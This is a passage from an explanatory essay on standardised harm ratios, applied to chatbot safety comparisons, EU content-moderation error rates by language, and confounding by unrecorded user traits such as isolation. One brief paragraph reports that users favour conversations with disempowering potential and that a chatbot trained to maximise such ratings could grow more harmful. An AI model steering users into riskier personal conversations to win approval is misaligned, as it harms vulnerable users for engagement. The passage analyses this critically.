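The engaging design nearly doubles the number of flagged conversations, but both chatbots have an SMR of 1 because each chatbot's expected count is based on its own mix of conversations. The extra 9,000 flagged conversations are counted as expected for users who like to discuss relationships. If the expected count used the plain chatbot's mix instead, the engaging chatbot would have a ratio of 1.95.

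The adjustment can make the engaging chatbot look safer. Suppose the 100,000 additional relationship conversations are mostly small talk, and the raters flag only 2% of them. The engaging chatbot now has 11,000 flagged conversations, still more than the plain one. But its expected count remains 18,500, because the reference rate comes from people with more serious problems. Its SMR is therefore 0.59. A company could lower its SMR this way without making any risky conversation safer.

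Companies may have an incentive to encourage personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A developer that trained its chatbot to maximise these ratings could increase both the number of personal conversations and the risk in each one. Adjusting for domain would detect only the increase in risk per conversation.

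Leaving domain out has the opposite fault, because it would penalise a chatbot built to support people through divorce for serving those people. Some of the extra conversations may also help users, and a count of flagged conversations can't measure that benefit.

The right adjustment depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer that wants to know whether its model handles health questions worse than a competitor's should adjust for domain. A regulator that wants to know the product's whole effect on its users should adjust only for characteristics they had before they started using it, such as age or their stated reason for signing up. Publishing both ratios would help. If a chatbot scored 1.0 after adjusting for domain and 1.9 after adjusting only for prior characteristics, its mix of topics would be the first possible cause to investigate.

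Users' prior characteristics are often missing from the data, and the topics of their first few conversations are an imperfect substitute because advertising may already have influenced them. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users to two designs and counting flagged conversations per user in each group. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, so the comparison needs no adjustment for domain. Counting per user also captures personal conversations that the more engaging design adds to people's existing use, which a rate per conversation could miss.

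## Automated content moderation in the languages of the European Union

Language is a safer stratum than topic because a chatbot can steer a conversation towards a new subject but rarely changes the language its user speaks. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union use software to remove millions of posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, already requires them to publish indicators of that software's accuracy in each of the EU's 24 official languages.

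Here the harm is a wrongful removal, and the exposure is the number of posts the software removed. Error rates differ enough between languages to distort a crude comparison. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 6.0% of the posts its software had removed in Romanian and 20.6% of those in Spanish, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A platform with the same restoration rates as Facebook in each language would therefore have a crude rate more than three times as high if its users all wrote in Spanish than if they all wrote in Romanian.

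### What platforms must report

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these down by official language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) adds a template, which has applied since 1 July 2025. It has rows in each language for the number of measures that software took alone, the number taken without automation, and three indicators:

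- **Precision** is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all posts that the software classified correctly.

In principle, an SMR can be calculated from these rows. If software removed nᵢ posts in language i with precision Pᵢ, it made nᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ) wrongful removals. Another platform's values of 1 − Pᵢ can serve as the reference rates. The calculation works only if both platforms fill in every row and measure precision in the same way.

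*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. Of the eight largest social media platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy indicators for all 24 languages. X covered seven and LinkedIn covered 22, although the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Country is a poor substitute for language in a place like Belgium, which has three official languages.

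The platforms also seem to calculate the indicators differently. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all describe the same set of posts, they determine what share of that set broke the rules:

Share = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The numerator is the share of posts that the software misclassified. The denominator is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking post, counting missed posts (1 − R) and wrongful removals (R/P − R). The table applies this formula to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

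| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

TikTok probably calculated its accuracy on posts it had already singled out, since it is very unlikely that 96% of all its posts break its rules. If it calculated recall on the same posts, its recall of 0.938 leaves out any violating content it never found. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may be lower than TikTok's only because Facebook tried to count what it had missed. Snapchat's figures imply an impossible share of violating posts, so the three figures can't all describe the same posts. Snapchat may have averaged them over several tools.

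Precision is easier to compare because it concerns only the posts that software removed, but someone still has to decide which removals were mistakes, and one company's figures can vary widely. Based on Meta's precision figures for the EU, 4% of automated removals on Facebook and 3% on Instagram were wrong in late 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives global enforcement precision in mid-2026 as about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, or error rates of about 9% and 8%. The figures cover different periods and places, and perhaps different kinds of decision. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information that platforms have so far published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless".

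### Comparing Instagram with Facebook

Meta's reports for the first half of 2025, the last before the new template, give one error measure for each language on both platforms. This automation overturn rate is the percentage of posts removed by software that Meta later restored, counting restorations up to the end of July 2025. Meta cautions that it restores some posts that were not removed in error and leaves some mistaken removals in place. The table shows eight of the 24 languages, with the Instagram figures from the companion report by Meta (2025).

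| Language | Facebook | Instagram | Instagram / Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% | 0.30 |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% | 0.38 |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.63 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 21.3% | 1.05 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 10.7% | 1.10 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 10.9% | 1.82 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 2.63 |

An SMR for Instagram, with Facebook's rates as the reference, also requires the number of automated removals in each language on Instagram. Meta's tables don't give that number, because they break removals down by type of violation instead. The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions can't provide it either, because platforms don't have to record the language of the content. *Trading nuance for scale* counts this omission among the DSA's blind spots. The database's decision counts also differ from those in some platforms' own reports.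 Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 29.95 million measures taken on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, excluding ads, but submitted only 0.17 million to the database.

Without the number of removals in each language, the published rates can only put bounds on the SMR. An SMR is a weighted average of the ratios in the last column, so Instagram's must lie between 0.29 and 2.63, the lowest and highest ratios among the 24 languages. This range is too wide to show which platform makes fewer mistakes. Instagram has a lower overturn rate than Facebook in eight languages, including English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and a higher one in the other 16.

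The next table completes the calculation with invented numbers of removals. The overturn rates behind it are Meta's.

| Language | Instagram removals (invented) | Restored at Instagram's rate | Expected at Facebook's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400,000 | 26,800 | 42,800 |
| Italian | 300,000 | 19,800 | 69,300 |
| Polish | 170,000 | 18,190 | 16,490 |
| Romanian | 120,000 | 13,080 | 7,200 |
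| Estonian | 10,000 | 1,680 | 640 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 79,550 | 136,430 |

The SMR is 79,550 / 136,430 = 0.58, so Instagram appears to make far fewer mistakes than Facebook would on the same languages. If the million removals had instead been 350,000 in Polish, 380,000 in Romanian, 200,000 in English, 50,000 in Italian and 20,000 in Estonian, the SMR would be 1.09, even though neither platform's error rate had changed in any language. The constant-ratio assumption fails here, and the 24 separate ratios are more useful than any single summary.

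The rate in each language is a crude rate because it combines different types of violation. On Facebook, posts restored after complaints equalled 7.6% of removals for nudity and 1.0% of removals for spam. These figures include decisions by human reviewers, and some complaints concern earlier removals, but the difference is large. Italian may have a high overturn rate because more of its removals are for nudity. Adjusting for Meta's 14 main types of violation as well as for language would create 336 strata, many of them nearly empty.

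### Small and missing languages

Even with language alone, some strata may be very small. Suppose a reference platform's software removed only 40 posts in Maltese, and the platform restored 10 of them. The reference rate is 25%, but its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 38%. The standard error used earlier for the SMR treats the reference rates as exact. When they aren't, the expected count has a standard error of its own:

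SE(E) = √Σ (nᵢ² × rᵢ × (1 − rᵢ) / mᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of removals on the platform under comparison, and mᵢ is the number on the reference platform. The effect depends on how much of the compared platform's content is in the small language. In this invented example, each platform has 100,000 removals, and the reference rate in all other languages is known precisely to be 12%.

| Removals in Maltese | Expected count | 95% interval for expected count | SMR if observed equals expected |
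|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12,260 | 11,990 to 12,530 | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.02) |
| 20,000 | 14,600 | 11,920 to 17,280 | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.23) |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the Maltese reference rate. A platform with little Maltese content can ignore that uncertainty, but for the platform with 20,000 Maltese removals, one more restored Maltese post on the reference platform would add 500 to the expected count.

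One remedy is to pool several small languages into a single stratum. This helps if their error rates are similar, but on Facebook they often aren't. The overturn rate is 24.7% in Maltese, 10.2% in Latvian and 6.4% in Estonian, so a pooled rate would be much too low for a platform used mainly in Malta.

Shrinkage is a more gradual remedy. It pulls each language's rate towards the average, and pulls hardest where there are few data. If the reference platform restored xᵢ of its mᵢ removals in language i, and r̄ is the average rate across languages, the adjusted rate is:

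Adjusted rate = (xᵢ + K × r̄) / (mᵢ + K)

The constant K has the same effect as adding K removals that were overturned at the average rate. A common choice is K = r̄(1 − r̄)/τ² − 1, where r̄ is the average rate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across languages. Facebook's 24 overturn rates average 12.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. Using that standard deviation for τ gives a K of about 32, but K should be higher because some of the spread is due to chance and the true rates vary less.

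With K at 32, the Maltese rate falls from 25% to (10 + 32 × 0.127) / 72 = 19.5%, and its standard error falls from 6.8 to about 4.6 percentage points. The rate for a language with 100,000 removals would barely change. The second platform's expected count from Maltese falls from 5,000 to about 3,900.

Shrinkage makes the rates steadier, but it can be unfair. If the software is wrong 25% of the time in Maltese, a platform with the same error rate will have a Maltese ratio of 25 / 19.5 = 1.28. Medicare's model had a similar fault with small hospitals. Shrinking towards the average for languages with similar moderation resources would be better, if those languages have similar error rates.

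If a language has no data, mᵢ and xᵢ are zero and the shrinkage formula returns the average, so the estimate contains no information specific to that language. This matters for anyone using X as a reference, because X gave accuracy indicators for only seven of the 24 languages.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them in languages missing from the reference. Of these removals, 12,000 were wrong, including 1,200 in the missing languages. The reference rates for the other languages give an expected count of 10,800 wrongful removals. Dividing 12,000 by 10,800 gives an SMR of 1.11, which is wrong because the numerator includes languages that the denominator leaves out. Excluding those languages from the numerator as well gives 10,800 / 10,800 = 1.00, a valid ratio for the 90% of removals in languages the reference covers.

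To cover all the removals, an analyst has to assume a rate for the missing languages. Assuming Facebook's lowest overturn rate, 5.9%, gives an SMR of 1.05, and assuming its highest, 24.7%, gives 0.90. Publishing both SMRs would show readers that the platform could be slightly worse or slightly better than the reference.

### Posts in two languages, or none

Some posts use more than one language. The European Commission gives the example of a video with German speech and English subtitles. The video counts under the language of the part that breaks the rules, or under both languages if both parts break them equally. Counting it under both creates the same double counting as Claude's overlapping topics, which analysts can avoid by counting half the video in each language. Chatbot conversations that switch languages could have their own stratum when they are common enough.

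The template's accuracy figures by language exclude posts that break the rules only through their images, because these posts belong to no language. Such exclusions could be large. Meta's overall overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram is 4.1%, but the lowest rate for any language on either platform is 5.9%, so the overall rate must include many decisions outside the language tables. Many of these may be account closures, since Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in six months but removed only 19 million ordinary posts. An SMR based on the language tables would not cover these decisions.

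### Errors that nobody finds

An overturn rate counts only the mistakes that are discovered. Usually a user has to appeal, and someone has to understand the post well enough to see that the removal was wrong. Davy points out that people and groups differ considerably in how readily they appeal. Platforms also employ very different numbers of reviewers for different languages. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish, one for Maltese and none for Irish.

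An older report from X listed 1,275 moderators, of whom 1,117 worked primarily in English and only one each in Bulgarian and Italian. The Media Leader describes research that found about 92,000 posts a day in Bulgarian on X, and 78 times as many in Italian. With so few people able to review it, the mistaken removal of an Italian user's post could easily go unnoticed.

Irish has the third-lowest overturn rate on Facebook, at 6.3%. The software may make few mistakes in Irish, or Meta may not find them. We can't tell which from the number of reviewers, because Maltese has only one reviewer and the highest overturn rate.

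The recorded error rate in a language is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that someone finds. If two platforms find the same share in each language, detection cancels out of the ratio of their rates in that language. It still affects the overall SMR, which gives less weight to languages where most errors stay hidden. The comparison becomes misleading when one platform searches for errors more thoroughly than the other.

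In this invented example, a reference platform and a new platform each remove 50,000 posts in a large language and 50,000 in a small one. The new platform has improved its software for the small language and hired reviewers who speak it.

| | Reference platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, large language | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Found | 3,000 (60%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Wrongful removals, small language | 10,000 | 5,000 |
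| Found | 2,000 (20%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| All wrongful removals | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| All found | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| SMR from errors found | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The new platform wrongly removes a third fewer posts, so its true ratio is 0.67. But its SMR is 1.20, because the reference rate for the small language is 4%, while the true rate is 20%. A platform could improve its score by dismissing its reviewers for small languages.

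The best remedy is for auditors to check a random sample of automated removals in every language, using fluent reviewers, instead of relying on appeals. If the true error rate were 10%, an estimate from 400 posts would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Covering all 24 languages would take 9,600 checks, which is little work for companies of this size, though Meta would need to find a reviewer who reads Irish.

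Estimating missed violations is harder because auditors must sample the posts that remain online. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 400 will usually contain none. Auditors would need far larger samples, or would have to concentrate on posts that look suspicious and weight the results accordingly.

When an AI model searches chatbot conversations for harm, differences in how well it understands each language can also distort comparisons of harm rates. In Anthropic's study of Claude, the human check of the AI's ratings covered only English conversations, so it can't show how many harmful cases the AI misses in other languages. A rater that understands Maltese poorly could give a chatbot a low harm rate in Maltese even if the chatbot often causes harm. Developers could test for this by having fluent speakers rate a random sample of conversations in each language, including ones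 the AI rated harmless.

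## Danish doctors and the effect of an unrecorded trait

Even when every harm is found and counted, an SMR can mislead if the strata leave out something that affects the risk. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an 1882 example by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, based on 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of all Danish men of the same ages, the doctors would have had 301 deaths, so their SMR was 1.13 and medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard repeated the calculation with separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the rural districts, the expected count rose to 392 and the SMR fell to 0.87.

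| District | Doctors' years at risk | Deaths | Expected, national rates | Expected, district rates | SMR, national | SMR, district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 7,127 | 108 | 98 | 156 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Provincial towns | 9,557 | 159 | 143 | 183 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Rural districts | 4,214 | 74 | 60 | 53 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| All | 20,897 | 341 | 301 | 392 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

The result reversed because death rates were higher in the towns, where most of the doctors lived. At the doctors' ages, death rates in Copenhagen were 156 / 98 = 1.6 times the national rates, while rural rates were about 0.9 times the national rates. The doctors spent 80% of their years in Copenhagen and the towns, but the national rates were so close to the rural ones that fewer than a third of all Danish men can have lived in those places. The first calculation therefore compared mostly urban doctors with mostly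 rural men.

Chance doesn't explain either result. The usual shortcut gives 95% intervals of 1.01 to 1.25 for the first SMR and 0.78 to 0.96 for the second, so the first is entirely above 1 and the second entirely below it. These intervals allow for random variation in the number of deaths, but not for a missing category. The second SMR also hides a difference between districts, since rural doctors had 40% more deaths than other men in the countryside.

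Westergaard could correct his comparison because he knew where the doctors lived. William Dale couldn't do the same when he compared deaths in a London annuity society with those expected from a life table for Breslau. *The Method of Expected Number of Deaths, 1786-1886-1986* (Keiding, 1987) gives Dale's figures from 1777 as 93 deaths against 163 expected, an SMR of 0.57. Dale presumed that the people who joined trusted in their own health, because an annuity pays only while its owner lives. He presumed that husbands who joined a society that paid their widows doubted theirs. Nobody had recorded the members' health when they joined, so he couldn't adjust for it.

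### Traits that nobody records about AI users

People choose chatbots for personal reasons too. An isolated person may prefer a companion app, and someone planning a fraud may look for a chatbot with weak safeguards. Usage logs rarely record isolation, prior illness, poor literacy or intent to misuse, yet any of these could make harm more likely within a stratum such as "adults, English, personal advice".

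In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how much the safety of the same reply can depend on the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money, and used another AI model to rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. The replies scored about 5, or "safe", when the rater was given no information about the user. They scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, with several problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

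Users could in principle close this gap by describing their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either the facts people said they would disclose or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The researchers didn't check their ratings against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

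Real usage data also show the same model getting different results with different users. *RAW* (2026) measures how much less likely users are to continue after a chatbot refuses a request. For the same version of GPT-4o, re-engagement fell by 7.6 percentage points per refusal among general users of WildChat, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with added risky conversations. This is a commercial loss rather than a harm, but a league table that listed the two results separately would still give the same model two different ranks.

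### The size of the bias

Suppose that a trait makes users *k* times as likely to come to harm. Within one stratum, users with the trait account for a share *p* of the system's conversations and a share *q* of the reference population's. If everyone else has a harm rate of *r*, and the system performs exactly at the reference level for both kinds of user, the two average rates are:

System's rate = (1 − p) × r + p × k × r = r × (1 + p(k − 1))

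Reference rate = r × (1 + q(k − 1))

The SMR should be 1. But an analyst who can't see the trait has to divide one average by the other:

SMR = (1 + p(k − 1)) / (1 + q(k − 1))

If isolated users are 20 times as likely to come to harm as other users, and account for 5% of the system's conversations and 1% of the reference population's, the SMR is 1.95 / 1.19 = 1.64. The system looks 64% worse than the reference, although it is just as safe as the reference for each kind of user. If it were 20% safer than the reference for both kinds, its SMR would still be 0.8 × 1.64 = 1.31.

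The bias has a ceiling. However dangerous the trait is, the ratio can't exceed p/q, which is 5 in this example. Multiplying out the claim that the SMR is at most p/q gives:

q + pq(k − 1) ≤ p + pq(k − 1)

The terms in k are the same on both sides, so the claim is true whenever q is no larger than p. The next table shows how the ratio approaches the ceiling of 5 for a rare trait and a common one.

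| Risk multiplier (k) | SMR if p = 5%, q = 1% | SMR if p = 50%, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 3.62 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 4.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.64 | 4.96 |

This ceiling played a part in the argument over smoking. Sceptics in the 1950s suggested that some unmeasured characteristic X might both cause lung cancer and incline people to smoke. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain this, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers, it would have to be at least 60 times as common. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes how the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used such limits in 1959 to argue that nobody could name a plausible candidate for X. A chatbot with an SMR of 1.2 is much harder to judge, because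 a sufficiently dangerous hidden trait could explain the excess if it were only a little over 1.2 times as common among the chatbot's users.

Researchers who study workplaces have found the bias fairly small. Axelson and Steenland (1988), in *Indirect Methods of Assessing the Effects of Tobacco Use in Occupational Studies*, apply a version of the formula to lung cancer. In their reference population, 40% are moderate smokers with 10 times the risk of a non-smoker, and 10% are heavy smokers with 20 times the risk. A workforce with 45% moderate and 15% heavy smokers would have a ratio of 1.22 from smoking alone. Even if every worker smoked heavily, the ratio would be only 3.08. The bias can also hide harm. In the most extreme case Axelson and Steenland cite, adjusting for smoking raised the SMR of bakers and cooks from 1.57 to 2.25.

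Their reassurance depends on smoking being common. If half the reference population has a trait, no group can have it more than twice as often, but a group can have a rare trait many times as often. *Meta-analysis under imbalance in measurement of confounders in cohort studies* gives one of Flanders and Khoury's limits, which applies when *p* is unknown: k / (1 − q + qk). This is the bias that would result if every user of the system had the trait. If *k* is 20, the limit is 1.9 for a trait shared by half the reference population and 16.8 for one shared by 1%.

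### Splitting until the result stops changing

Westergaard advised dividing the data until no disturbing cause remained. If a further division left the result unchanged, he considered that a safe sign of success. Whether the rule works depends on how the missing trait relates to the recorded ones, as two invented versions of the 1.64 example show. In both, the harm rate per 100,000 conversations is 200 for isolated users and 10 for everyone else.

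In one version, isolation varies with the time of day. On every system, isolated users account for 10% of conversations at night and none during the day. Half of the system's conversations take place at night, compared with 10% of the reference population's, so isolated users account for 5% of the system's conversations overall and 1% of the reference's. Dividing by time of day solves the problem, because the system and the reference both have 29 harms per 100,000 conversations at night and 10 during the day. The SMR falls from 1.64 to 1.00.

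In the other version, isolated people are drawn to the system but otherwise use it like anyone else. They account for 5% of its conversations and 1% of the reference population's at every hour, in every language and on every topic. Dividing the data by any of these produces strata that each have a ratio of 1.64, so the overall SMR stays at 1.64. An analyst following Westergaard's rule would see no change after three divisions and accept a badly biased result as safe.

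An analyst who follows the rule can also stop too soon. If Westergaard had begun by dividing the doctors by month of birth, the SMR would probably have stayed close to 1.13, and he would have had no reason to try dividing them by district.

Westergaard believed that dividing the data into enough groups would leave only the variation expected by chance. In 1917 the economist Edgeworth doubted that this "panacea" would always work. It also wouldn't reveal a hidden trait. If each conversation has a 5% chance of being with someone at 20 times the risk, the monthly number of harms varies just as it would if every user had the average risk.

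Using a chatbot can affect a person's loneliness, just as it can affect the topic of a conversation, so loneliness should define strata only if it was measured beforehand. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which conversations on personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversations.

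### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

An analyst with no data on a trait can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a limit that needs only two numbers, the trait's relative frequency (p/q) and its effect on risk (k):

Largest possible bias = (p/q × k) / (p/q + k − 1)

With a p/q of 5 and a *k* of 20, the limit is 4.17. The bias in the example is only 1.64, because the limit assumes the worst case, in which all of the system's users and 20% of the reference population have the trait. Anyone who knows the trait is rare can use the exact formula to get a tighter limit.

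The E-value condenses the same idea into one figure. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula, in which R is the observed ratio, or 1 divided by that ratio if it is below 1:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

To explain the whole result, a trait must reach the E-value in its relative frequency, its effect on risk, or both.

| Result | SMR | E-value |
|---|---|---|
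| Chatbot A in the opening example | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Chatbot B in the opening example | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 0.18 | 10.6 |

Waymo's result is robust by this standard. To explain the result, a hazard missing from the benchmark would have to be at least ten times rarer in Waymo's driving or multiply the crash risk by at least ten, and the other of these two effects would have to be strong as well. Chatbot A's result is fragile. If isolated users have 20 times more risk than other users and account for 1% of the reference population's conversations, A would have an SMR of 1.20 if they accounted for only 2.3% of its conversations. The E-value for the lower end of A's interval, 1.03, is only 1.21.

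Ding and VanderWeele claim only that their method can calculate, without assumptions, how strong an unmeasured trait must be to explain a result. Deciding that no such trait exists still requires judgement, and for chatbots there is little evidence to base it on. The method also covers only unmeasured traits, so it does not account for differences in how companies count harms.

### Harms that the system could not have caused

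Researchers without smoking records can look at other diseases that smoking causes. *Methods of control for smoking in occupational cohort mortality studies* (Steenland, Beaumont and Halperin, 1984) describes a study of pesticide workers who had an excess of lung cancer but not of emphysema, cardiovascular disease or several other smoking-related illnesses. Heavy smoking would have raised the rates of those diseases too, so it was unlikely to explain the lung cancer.

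Statisticians now call such a comparison a negative-control outcome. For a chatbot, an analyst could use hospital admissions for self-harm in the year before each user signed up. The chatbot can't have caused them, but isolation or illness would make them more common. If the users had 1.3 times as many earlier admissions as expected, the analyst could divide the chatbot's SMR by 1.3.

Dividing by the ratio for earlier admissions removes the bias completely only if the hidden trait distorts both ratios equally. Suppose isolation multiplies the risk of later harm by 20 but the risk of earlier admissions by only 10. With shares of 5% and 1%, the ratio for earlier admissions is 1.45 / 1.09 = 1.33. Dividing 1.64 by 1.33 leaves 1.23, so the correction removes more than half of the false excess. It would increase the bias if the ratio for earlier admissions were below 1 or above 1.64² = 2.69. The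 method requires health records linked to user accounts, and therefore the users' consent.

Another option is to choose a reference population that probably shares the trait. Steenland and colleagues cite welders who had 30% more lung cancer deaths than expected from national rates. The excess was similar when they were compared with non-welders from the same union, who might be expected to smoke about as much. A developer could likewise compare one version of a chatbot with another instead of with the whole industry. Even groups that seem similar can differ in the trait, however. In one sample of blue-collar workers, the share who smoked ranged from 36% among stationary engineers to 72% among roofers.

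### Asking a sample of users

A survey can estimate *p* directly, without identifying the trait in every conversation. If 5% of 1,000 randomly chosen users are isolated, the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%. With a *k* of 20 and a *q* of 1%, the estimated bias is between about 1.4 and 1.9. The analyst also needs *q* from the reference population and *k* from other research, and has to weight users by their number of conversations.

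A small survey can miss a real difference in an unrecorded trait. Steenland and colleagues describe a study of heavy equipment operators in which researchers surveyed 107 current workers and found that 25% had never smoked, compared with 31% of men nationally. Because the difference was not statistically significant, the researchers concluded that smoking was unlikely to have affected their results. But the margin of error was about 8 percentage points, too wide to rule out a sizeable difference. Workers made ill by smoking may also have left before the survey, just as the users a chatbot has harmed most may no longer be available to survey.

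Linking survey answers to conversations gives more information, but fewer people take part. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. They offered $4 for the survey and another $20 for chat histories, which 237 people, about a fifth, supplied. The researchers corrected for the missing histories with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how people who share their chats differ from those who don't. The correction depends on that model being right, and people with the most disturbing conversations may be the least willing to share them, for reasons that survey answers don't capture.

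### Assigning users at random

In 1918 Westergaard described a method that needs no list of traits. A Danish hospital had given serum to diphtheria patients who arrived on one day and not to those who arrived on the next, so the two groups were probably alike in every respect, recorded or not. Assigning chatbot users at random achieves this more reliably. It makes *p* and *q* equal on average, so the bias disappears whatever the value of *k*.

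If there are 20 harms per 100,000 conversations, a trial needs about 2.2 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, and more if the harms cluster in a few users. A large developer has enough traffic to test two versions of its own chatbot this way. Comparing rival companies' chatbots requires volunteers who will use whichever one they are assigned, and isolated or ill people may be less likely to sign up. The trial with 981 people was large enough to measure loneliness, but would probably have missed a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

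A small experiment can go further in combination with other data. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Assign models to a small group of users at random and record how each reply turns out.
2. Learn from this experiment how the outcome depends on the prompt and the reply.
3. Run every model on the same stored prompts and predict the outcomes of its replies.

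Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replayed prompts are enough for a fair comparison. Ordinary usage logs, where people chose their own model, can make the estimates more precise but can't make them valid. The proof assumes that the replayed models behave as they do in real use, that the experiment covers similar prompts and replies, and that the user's hidden state affects the reply only through the stored prompt. They acknowledge that this last assumption fails when a conversation has several rounds, because the user's state shapes each new message. The method is therefore better suited to studying single answers than a dependence that builds up over months.

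Researchers can also hold the mix of users constant by simulating them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested eight chatbot configurations with the same vulnerable personas at the same stages of a crisis, using ten trials for each of 12 combinations of persona and stage, so differences in the people each chatbot attracts could not affect the results. The comparison assumes that simulated users behave like real ones. Ten trials are also too few to show that a harm is rare, because a chatbot with no failures in ten could still fail about a quarter of the time.

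### Whether to adjust for vulnerability

All these methods try to remove the effect of users' vulnerability, but there is a case for leaving it in. The system in the 1.64 example has 195 harms per million conversations, 100 of them to isolated users. If the analyst could observe isolation and adjust for it, all 195 harms would be "expected" and the SMR would be 1.00. By the argument for leaving the effect in, 1.00 is the wrong answer because a company whose product attracts isolated people ought to make it safe for them.

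This objection is stronger for chatbots than for mortality statistics. Old people die more often than young people in any profession, so adjusting for age doesn't excuse deaths that a profession causes. But a *k* of 20 for isolated users partly reflects how the chatbots in the reference population treat those users. If they all treat them badly, adjustment makes that shared failure the standard. Adjusting for intent to misuse can similarly excuse weak safeguards, if those safeguards are what attracted the fraudsters.

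Refusing to adjust can also mislead regulators. Suppose a third chatbot, C, also has 5% of its conversations with isolated users but halves their risk, to 100 harms per 100,000 conversations. It has 145 harms per million conversations, compared with 119 for the reference population, so its unadjusted SMR is 1.22. Adjusting for isolation lowers this to 0.74. A regulator who looked only at the unadjusted figure would penalise the chatbot that protects isolated people best. The company could improve its score by turning isolated users away, and they might then move to a chatbot that is twice as dangerous for them.

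A stricter reference rate largely answers both objections. William Farr measured English districts against the healthiest ones, and a regulator could set the reference rate for isolated users at the best level any chatbot has achieved. If that were 50 harms per 100,000 conversations, the expected count would be 95 + 25 = 120 per million conversations. The original system would score 195 / 120 = 1.63 and C would score 145 / 120 = 1.21. C's lower score reflects its better care, but neither company can treat the high risk to isolated users as normal. The regulator should also publish the harm rate for isolated users separately, since they are only 5% of the traffic.

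This solution works only if someone can tell which users are isolated. Without a survey or a linked record, developers have to infer such traits from what people write, or guess them with a classifier, as some now do with age.

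## ChatGPT users in distress, a category read from the conversation

OpenAI already looks for signs of distress in what people write to ChatGPT, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show them in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied those shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get the headcounts in the table.

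| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show signs of more than one problem, so the three groups together could contain between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

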